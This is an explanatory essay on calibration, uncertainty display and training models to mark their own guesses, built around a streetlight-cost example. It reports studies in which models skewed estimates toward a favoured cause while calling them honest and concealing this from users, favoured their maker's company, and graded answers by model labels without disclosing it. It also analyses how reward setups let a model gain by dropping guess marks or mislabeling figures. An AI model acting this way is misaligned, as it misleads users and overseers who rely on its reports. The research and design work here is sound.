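The ranges in *CausalDS* were much less stable than the estimates. On some tasks, the same model gave an excellent range in one run and a very bad one in the next. An application that asks for a range only once may get an unusually bad one, so asking several times is worthwhile even if the estimate stays the same.

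Asking for several estimates in a single reply takes less compute. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared one estimate with a weighted average of five. In one example, the model judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for a single estimate, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five, whose weighted average was 1.925%.

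The experiment tested six model configurations, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang had registered 45 statistical tests in advance, not all of which compared the two formats. Eleven found an effect in a clear direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about, and it was a change for the worse. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, its answers were about 10 percentage points further from 100% if it had to give five estimates.

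In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on one set of probability problems and by 2.05 on another. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same five numbers changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights, not from applying them. Five numbers written in one reply also influence one another, so they can't replace five separate conversations.

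### Widening the range to fit the record

A developer who knows how often a model's past ranges missed can correct the new ones. The method, *conformal prediction*, needs no access to the model's internals. The version that Epstein and colleagues used works like this:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers and ask the model for a range for each.
2. Measure how far each true value lies outside its range. If it lies inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
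3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k*, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance. (If the distance is negative, the range shrinks.)

Suppose the assistant has given 90% ranges for the labour cost of 19 earlier jobs and the invoices have now arrived. Then *k* is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th distance is $50, the range of $60 to $150 becomes $10 to $200. With the other inputs unchanged, the range for the payback time widens from 4.5–6.1 years to 3.6–6.9 years.

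Adding a fixed $50 makes little sense if some questions are about the cost of lamps and others about the cost of bridges, so Hobor and colleagues made the correction proportional to the width of each range. They divided each error by the width of the model's range, found the value *q* in the required position, and set the new range to the estimate plus or minus *q* times the old width.

In their test, *q* was typically between 2 and 5. Their formula adds *q* full widths on each side of the estimate, so these values make the ranges four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they describe. With a *q* of 2, for example, a range of $80 to $100 around an estimate of $90 would become $50 to $130. The correction has to be this large because the original ranges were so narrow and a 95% range has to contain all but the largest errors.

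The corrected ranges came close to 95% coverage in most groups of questions. Epstein and colleagues also reached nearly the right coverage. Their ranges were wider, but the average interval score for 99% ranges still fell by more than half. The correction doesn't improve the estimate, but it shows how little readers can conclude from it.

Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. This isn't enough for a 95% range, because *k* would be 16 and there would be only 15 distances. The formula needs at least 9 known answers for a 90% range, 19 for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range. With so few answers, one unusual job can change the result considerably, so more are better.

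The guarantee holds only if the new question could equally well have been one of the old ones. A record built on city contracts may not suit a remote village, and a record for one model doesn't carry over to its successor. The model must also be unable to recall the known answers, or its ranges will look better than they are. Even then, the promised 90% is an average over all the questions, so ranges can be too wide for the easy ones and too narrow for the hard ones.

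A developer with no such record can still show the model's range, but shouldn't present it as a tested 90% range. It is safer to assume that the real uncertainty in the labour cost is at least as wide as $60 to $150.

### Confidence in a single answer

Models can do better when they only have to say how likely an answer is to be right. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability in the same reply. Some questions tested calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

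Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst, scored 0.367, mainly because it was far too confident about spatial questions and the wording of books.

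The volunteer scored nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with the model's 82.7%. Someone who knows less can make up for it by being honest about what they don't know. An assistant can do the same when it estimates a labour cost it has never seen.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

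To study this pattern, the researchers created a test called LifeEval, in which a model predicted a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The model also had to state the chance that its prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probabilities came from US life tables. For predictions within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were more confident when the task was easier, but their confidence rose much less than the actual probability did.

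On LifeEval, reasoning models matched their confidence to their accuracy much better than the others did. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and their predictions had a 54.2% chance of being right. Older chat models had an average confidence of 66.5%, but their predictions had only a 52.8% chance of being right. The chat models also gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, so the "60%" in the streetlight answer may be no more precise than "somewhat more likely than not".

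LifeEval gives models a range and tests their estimate of its probability, rather than having them supply a range for a given probability. This suits the council, which needs to know how likely labour is to cost less than $117 a lamp. The reasoning models' good results are encouraging for such questions, but their training data may have included the life tables, and no such table exists for this town's contractors.

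Developers can also check a probability against a range without knowing the true value. Suppose the model's 90% range for the cost of labour is $60 to $150. If high costs tail off more slowly than low ones, as in a lognormal distribution, this range implies about a 77% chance that labour will cost less than $117. But the model's stated chance of paying back in time was only 60%. Doubt about the hours of use could explain the difference. If it doesn't, the range, the probability or both are wrong.

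### What the internal signals add

A model's internal state can indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of small open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's signal correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

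Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here it stayed below 0.04. The model's internal state contained information about accuracy, but the model made almost no use of it when stating its confidence.

When the model only rated its confidence, its internal directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar then read the internal accuracy signal and adjusted the model's state so that its stated confidence matched that signal. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

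Only someone with access to the model's internals can make that adjustment, but any developer can ask for confidence in a separate request. It's unclear whether asking separately helps with larger models, because the best models still did well when ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence together. The experiments with probes also used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a similar signal exists for a made-up price.

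### Estimates that lean towards an outcome

Widening a range allows for error in either direction, but an estimate can also be biased in one direction for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had made a bet and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other trials swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would give estimates that favored the good cause half the time.

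Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that sent the money to the good cause about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 was the least biased of the leading models, at 58%. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if the estimate was below 40 million. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, repeatedly describing the result as honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. For all the models, the final answers that users see mostly didn't mention this.

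The effect also appeared in a more ordinary question, in which a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a model could take the question to be about that company specifically.

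Betley and colleagues caution against using these results to rank models, since they developed most of the tests on Claude. Many of the biases were small, and the system prompt from Anthropic's app often greatly reduced the bias in the donation test. But anyone who has to check an assistant can use the same method. They can write two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, ask each many times, and see whether the estimates shift. A single answer can't reveal the bias, because it doesn't show what the model would have written if that detail had been different.

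For the streetlights, the detail might be that the council hopes to approve the project, or that its limit is 5.5 years. Either detail could lead a model to estimate a labour cost just under $117, with no sign of that influence in its answer. The application can reduce this risk by asking for the labour cost in a separate request that describes the work but omits the council's hopes and limit.

### Ratings

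The project's rating of 7 out of 10 can't be compared with a true value, so coverage and the Brier score don't apply to it. A developer can check probabilities by comparing many predictions with whether the events happened. A rating can still be good or bad, but the developer has to test it by examining how the assistant produces it.

A score first needs a stated scale. "7 out of 10" means little unless the reader knows what would earn a 5 or a 9. The assistant could define 10 as a payback time under three years with firm prices for every input, and 1 as a project that never pays back. After writing the scale, it may find that the payback time and the list of missing prices are more informative to the council than the score.

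The assistant should also give the same score when it rates the same project again. A developer can test this by running the request 20 times in separate conversations. If the scores range from 5 to 9, the assistant can report that range or leave the rating out. If nearly every score is 7, the rating is consistent, but it could still be biased.

Finally, the score shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled as the work of different models. Every agent tested gave higher scores to answers labelled with a stronger model's name. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored answers higher when the label was Claude Opus 3 than when it was GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the scores. Telling the agents to grade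 fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

Hiding such details is more reliable than asking the model to ignore them. The council's assistant could rate competing offers with the suppliers' names removed, then repeat the ratings with the offers in a different order. It should also change a detail that matters, such as the cost of labour. Raising that from $90 to $300 a lamp lengthens the payback time from 5.0 to 8.7 years. If the project still gets 7 out of 10, the rating doesn't measure whether it is worth doing.

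## How to word and display the mark

Suppose the application has recorded the $90 labour cost as an estimate, with a plausible range of $60 to $150. Whether the council notices that it is an estimate depends on the mark's wording and position, and on how many digits the figure has. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly with official statistics or expressions of doubt. None of the experiments below compared different ways of marking where a number came from, so applying their results to a phrase such as "my estimate" is an inference.

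### "My estimate" or "roughly"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or "It's not clear, but it seems like".

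| Wording of the AI's answers | Participants agreed with the AI | Participants were right | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Compared with expressing no doubt, the first-person wording significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording's effects were smaller and not significant, but the two wordings differed significantly only in how willing people were to use the system. Impersonal doubt still clearly lowered agreement with the answers that contained it. People in that group agreed with 70.9% of those answers and 84.7% of the rest.

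This is weak evidence for preferring the first person, and the AI's answers date from July 2023. Expressing doubt seems to matter more than the choice of pronoun. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, the same rate as for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", but they relied on answers that began "I would answer it's" 68% of the time.

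*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate. Microsoft recommends first-person wording, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

A mark of origin should use the first person, mainly because it identifies who produced the number. "Roughly $90" could be a contractor's rounded price, and "It is estimated that labour costs $90" leaves out who estimated it. "Studies suggest $90" is worse because, like "reportedly", it implies a source that doesn't exist.

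Readers may not take words like "estimated" or "around" as a sign of doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed people news reports about British statistics. Those who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the number no more uncertain than those who read "116,000". Adding "around" to a migration figure also made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought it was.

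"My estimate" also contains the weak word "estimate", so it may not be clear enough on its own. "My own guess, because I found no contractor's price" shows that the number came from the assistant and that a contractor's price is missing, so the council knows what to ask for.

### A point, a range or a word

In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a number, such as the 1,484,000 people unemployed in the UK. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

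The drop for the range wasn't significant in that experiment, but the researchers found a small, significant drop when they pooled four experiments. They also tested a range on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Readers saw an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" as slightly less certain than a plain 3.9%, but trusted it about as much.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about a COVID-19 hospitalisation rate. Adding a range to the rate slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. A sentence that mentioned uncertainty without giving a range could lower trust in both.

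These were official or scientific figures, which usually deserve trust. A made-up labour cost deserves less, so the format that preserves the most trust isn't necessarily the best one for it. A range is still better than "could be higher or lower", because the council can use it in calculations.

Readers don't seem to take much notice of how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of its uncertainty didn't change significantly. The assistant should therefore work out what the range means for the decision. "Payback takes 4.5 to 6.1 years, depending on labour" is more useful to the council than "$60 to $150" alone.

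The assistant should also keep the central number. In one of the experiments, a range alone and a number followed by "±" both lowered trust, but a number with a range in brackets did not. A "±" would misrepresent the labour cost, because its range extends $30 below the estimate and $60 above it.

Words such as "likely" are a poor replacement for a probability. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), decades of research have found that people attach widely varying numbers to the same word. Language models give the same word a higher number when they already treat the statement as true. "About 60%" avoids both problems, provided the assistant adds that the figure is its own judgement.

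### How many digits

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people usually take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. They also take exact numbers as a sign of knowledge. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a price-guessing game in which 163 people chose advisers from the audience and preferred those who gave more precise estimates, such as $63 instead of $60.

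Giving more weight to precise estimates is a sensible rule of thumb with people, but a language model can write "$92.35" with no more information than when it writes "$90". Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that human estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them were more confident.

It's less clear whether readers treat an AI's digits the same way. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 people the shop price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the retailer gave the price, people guessed $8.20 below a $30 price but only $4.70 below a $29.75 one. When the price was supposedly a computer program's average of several shops' prices, the extra digits had no significant effect.

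An AI assistant is a program that talks like a person, so either result might apply. *When do you trust AI?* (2021) points towards the first. In five studies, consumers rated information from an AI more highly when its numbers were precise. The studies predate today's chatbots, but they are a good reason not to give a guess more digits than the evidence supports.

A simple rule follows from the width of the range. If *w* is the upper end minus the lower end, round the figure to the nearest

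*r* = 10^⌊log₁₀ *w*⌋

which is the largest power of ten no greater than *w*. Any smaller digit would separate values that the assistant can't tell apart. Rounding moves the figure by at most *r*/2, which is never more than half the width of the range, so a figure in the middle of its range can't end up outside it.

| Figure | Plausible range | Width | Round to nearest | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
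| Labour per lamp | $60 to $150 | $90 | $10 | $90 |
| Total cost | $104,000 to $140,000 | $36,000 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Savings a year | $17,280 to $23,040 | $5,760 | $1,000 | $23,000 |
| Payback time | 4.5 to 6.1 years | 1.6 years | 1 year | 5 years |

The ranges for total cost and payback time come from the labour guess, and the range for savings assumes 3,000 to 4,000 hours of use a year. The assistant should calculate with unrounded numbers and round only the results. The ends of a range can keep an extra digit, because rounding 4.5 and 6.1 to whole years would shrink the range to 5 to 6.

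The rule limits the number of digits but doesn't replace the range. Even "$90" suggests a cost between $85 and $95, much narrower than $60 to $150. Rounding has another benefit, though. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that people who read news stories with round numbers later came closer to the precise values than people who had read the precise values.

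Rounding works less well for probabilities. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) defends off-the-cuff forecasts such as "12%", because a reader who sees "10%" can't tell whether the forecaster rounded it. Lewis would rather keep the digits and add how resilient the forecast is, meaning how far new information would be likely to move it. Keeping the digits matters most for small probabilities, since rounding 2% to the nearest 10% would make a rare event look impossible. An assistant can follow this advice by giving the basis for an estimate such as 60%.

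### Where to put the mark

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested where to show an AI's confidence. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

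People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no confidence information. The diagram led people to check less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

Because each position had its own type of display, the experiment can't separate the effects of placement and appearance. But it does show that more detailed marking can make people less careful. In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlights lowered trust, so the effect of colour is hard to predict.

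A mark also has to stay with its number when someone copies the answer, reads it aloud or summarises it. No experiment here measured this for marks of origin, but the format itself makes some losses predictable:

| Form of the mark | Copying | Speech | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words beside the figure | Stays if the reader copies the whole phrase | Stays | Stays if the summary keeps the phrase |
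| Separate column in a table | Stays if the reader copies the whole row | Stays if someone reads out the whole row | Easily lost, because a summary may use only the number |
| Colour | Lost in plain text | Lost | Lost |
| Footnote | Lost if the reader copies only the sentence | Lost, or heard long after the number | Easily lost |
| One statement for several figures | Lost if the reader copies a single figure | Stays if it comes just before the figures | May stay, but without a clear link to each figure |

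Words beside the figure are the safest mark for any number that the reader will act on or repeat. They work best as part of the sentence, because someone who copies "payback takes about 5 years, using my own guess for labour" would have to delete the mark deliberately to lose it. In speech, the mark should come before the number, as in "My guess for labour is ninety dollars".

A table should have a separate column for each number's origin, because a spreadsheet can't calculate with a number if "my estimate" is in the same cell. An assistant can cover several less important figures with one statement if it names them, as in "I have no source for the watts or the hours." If it wrote only "some figures are estimates", readers would have to guess which ones. Colour can draw attention to a written mark but shouldn't replace it, because some readers can't distinguish the colours.

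A citation should directly follow the number it supports. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when their support is weak. In "$200 plus $90 for labour (supplier's price list)", the citation seems to cover both numbers, so it should come right after the $200.

### Labels for other programs

Sometimes the reader is another program, such as a budgeting tool or a second AI agent. It needs the origin in a fixed field that ordinary code can check. The labour cost and the total could look like this:

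```
{"id": "labour", "value": 90, "unit": "USD per lamp",
 "origin": "estimated", "range": [60, 150],
 "range_tested": false, "source": null}

{"id": "total_cost", "value": 116000, "unit": "USD",
 "origin": "computed",
 "formula": "lamps * (lamp_price + labour)",
 "inputs": ["lamps", "lamp_price", "labour"]}
```

The application should fill in the origin from the trace, and the receiving program should treat a missing origin as unknown. The record keeps the unrounded total, because rounding should happen only in the display. Because the total depends on an estimate, the budgeting tool could block approval of the purchase until someone enters a contractor's price.

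An AI agent could read "my estimate" in the text instead, but its developer can't control how much difference the phrase makes. In October 2026, Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* measured the effect of a similar phrase. Models read a short description of a scene and judged how likely a statement about it was to be true. In separate requests, they judged it again with one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

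Plain statements moved the models' probabilities an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction, depending on the model and how Jhang ran it. The wording "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. For GPT-6.1, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to about 20, so hearsay still had about four-fifths of the effect.

The discount was also uneven. For GPT-6.1, hearsay that counted against the statement lost a third of its effect, while hearsay that supported it lost only a tenth. The share of changes in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. Jhang doesn't say how large the discount should have been, because the test had no correct probabilities to compare with. But a developer can't rely on the wording to make an agent treat guesses consistently.

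Wording that sounds authoritative adds to the problem. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 small models false statements in 19 styles. Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London", were among the most persuasive styles, while "might" and "My brother believes" were among the least. An assistant that adds an invented "studies suggest" to its guess could therefore mislead programs as well as people.

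### The streetlight answer in three versions

The first version has too many marks:

> Replacing the 400 streetlights (your figure) looks worthwhile (my judgement). Electricity costs $0.16 per kWh (quoted, electricity company). Each new lamp saves 90 watts (recalled, unverified) over 4,000 hours a year (recalled, unverified), so the town would save $23,040 a year (computed from quoted and recalled figures). Each lamp costs $200 (quoted, supplier) plus $90 for labour (estimated), so the project would cost $116,000 (computed, partly estimated). It would pay back in 5.0 years (computed, partly estimated) and is 60% likely (my judgement) to pay back within 5.5 years. The project rates 7 out of 10 overall (my judgement).

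Every mark is accurate, but the one on the labour cost looks no more important than the one on the number of streetlights. The council also can't tell how far off that figure might be or what to do about it.

The second version has too few:

> Replacing the 400 streetlights looks worthwhile. Electricity costs $0.16 per kWh and each new lamp saves 90 watts over about 4,000 hours a year, so the town would save around $23,040 a year. Each lamp costs $200 plus roughly $90 for labour (supplier's price list), so the project would cost an estimated $116,000 and pay back in about 5.0 years. Studies suggest a 60% chance of payback within 5.5 years. The project's overall rating is 7 out of 10.

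The example contains five hedges, but nothing in it marks the assistant's guess as its own. The citation appears to cover the labour cost, "studies suggest" is false, and "around $23,040" puts a vague word before an exact number.

The third version is well marked:

> Replacing the 400 streetlights would pay for itself in about 5 years if labour costs $90 a lamp, which is my own guess because I found no contractor's price. If labour costs $60 to $150 a lamp, payback would take 4.5 to 6.1 years. At $90, the project would cost about $120,000, including $200 for each lamp (supplier's price list), and save about $23,000 a year at $0.16 per kWh (electricity company's website). I assumed that each lamp saves 90 watts and runs for 4,000 hours a year, but I have no source for either number. Could you check the hours against your lighting schedule? At 3,000 hours a year, payback would take nearly 7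 years. I think there is about a 60% chance of payback within 5.5 years, but that is my own judgement and depends mostly on finding a contractor who charges less than $110 a lamp.

The payback time now comes first, in the same sentence as the guess behind it, so the council is likely to copy both into its minutes. The words "my own guess" show where the number came from, so "about" shows only that the assistant rounded it. The range appears with its effect on the payback time, and the council can see that it needs to get a contractor's price next.

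The total and the savings have fewer digits, and each citation follows the figure it supports. One statement covers both the watts and the hours because the assistant has no source for either. The hours also have a separate warning because the council can check them. The figure of 400 streetlights has no mark because it is the council's own.

The 60% now has a basis, and the 7 out of 10 no longer appears. The assistant rounds the $117 ceiling for labour down to $110 because at $120 the project would just miss the 5.5-year limit.

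This version is longer than the overmarked one, but the extra words describe what could change the result. In a spoken reply, the assistant could stop after the first paragraph.

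## Training a model to mark its guesses

A developer can instruct a model to mark its guesses, but habits rewarded in earlier training may still lead it to leave them unmarked. Further training can change those habits if it rewards the model more for marking a guess accurately than for stating the number confidently without a mark.

### Why ordinary training works against marks

In *reinforcement learning*, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with invented details. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher than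 declining to answer whenever the search fails.

Unlike "I don't know," a marked guess still contains a number, so a grader that checks only the number would give "$90" and "$90, my own guess" the same score. Graders that also judge how an answer reads can discourage the mark. Many developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use it as the grader. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers from the people whose comparisons they were trained on. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who read "I'm not sure" were a little less willing to use the system.

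Suppose this preference is worth 0.2 points, so that a bare guess earns 0.2 more than a marked one. A checker also looks for bare guesses and takes off 1 point for each one it catches. If it catches a share *s* of them, leaving out the mark changes the average reward by

0.2 − *s*

so marking pays only if the checker catches more than 20% of bare guesses. A checker that catches 30% but sees only half the answers catches 15% overall, and the model still gains by leaving out the mark.

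The developer can improve the checker, raise the penalty or remove the bonus. With a penalty of 5 points, catching 4% of unmarked guesses is enough to offset the bonus. But the checker will sometimes mistake a figure that the model looked up for a guess, and a high penalty makes those mistakes more harmful. The model can avoid the penalty by marking looked-up figures as guesses too.

### Rewarding honest confidence

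Kalai and colleagues would change how tests are scored and state the new rule in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point when *t* is 0.5 and 9 points when it is 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

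Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this rule as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, maths problems with randomly chosen thresholds. The model declined to answer about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

It works better to have the model state its confidence and let the application decide whether to show the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward for this called RLCR. It gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

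reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows the reward for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would give an average score of 0.3 in every row, so it wouldn't reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. The point for a right answer is still necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that nonsense scores 0, while an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average if the model states its confidence as *p*. RLCR therefore rewards the model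 for finding better answers as well as for rating them accurately.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward in a different way. They rescaled the threshold rule to keep its rewards between −1 and 1, had the application decline whenever the stated confidence was below the threshold, and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is 2*cz* − *c*², which is the RLCR formula multiplied out. The model no longer has to respond to a threshold in the question, which it had failed to learn to do.

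To measure the benefit, they compared each model's ratio of right to wrong answers when it could decline with its ratio when it answered everything. On a hard maths test, the option to decline multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small trained model and 1.2 for GPT-5. (They report logarithms, 0.806 and 0.207, which I take to be natural.) Each model is compared only with itself, so the result doesn't mean that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.

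The researchers also had the model rate each step of a solution, so that an application could highlight the doubtful ones. Replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" would have made the solution incoherent, just as deleting the labour cost would leave the council with no payback time. Nobody had labelled the steps as right or wrong, so the model learned from the final answers alone. The improvement was smaller, about 20%, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

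After training only on maths problems, the model was about as well calibrated on factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it knew far fewer of the answers. This suggests that a model can learn to rate its answers honestly in one subject and apply the skill in another. That matters for labour costs and other figures that rarely come with a known answer to train on.

### Why the training examples need to include doubt

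A model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time could state 70% confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR. The training reduced the model's calibration error but did not make it better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. On the harder of two maths tests, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

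The cause lies in what the model writes before reinforcement learning begins. The three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and were highly confident even when wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually writes. For each confidence value, the strength of the training signal is

(probability of writing the value) × (its average reward − the model's average reward)

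If a model writes "95%" in 99 cases out of 100, the signals for all the values add up to at most 0.02. The model may rarely write "30%", so it has little chance to learn that "30%" would have earned a higher reward.

To address this, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on example answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right answers get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%, so the targets still average 30%. They then used equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

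Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, models that started with this stage were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy was about the same as without it.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when training examples contain too little doubt. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and used the share of right answers for each question as the target confidence. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

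The training failed. Before it, a randomly chosen right answer had a 55.4% chance of having a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Afterwards the figure was 50.9%, close to the 50% that random confidence would give, and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence, so the model learned to give 95% confidence every time.

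When Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, in an experiment that wasn't part of the registered plan, the measure rose to 77.4%. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. The model had learned to use only two ratings, 95% and 5%, and the answers it gave those ratings were right 77.1% and 22.3% of the time, respectively.

A model that almost never writes "my own guess" will almost never receive the reward for writing it, so developers should first train it on example answers that mark their guesses. If they discard every answer that contains a guess as low quality, they will remove the examples the model most needs.

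### Labels for where a figure came from

These methods teach a model to show how likely a figure is to be right, but not where it came from. The same kind of training could reward a model for marking each figure's origin, but the grader would need to know the true origin. The design proposed below still needs to be tested as a whole.

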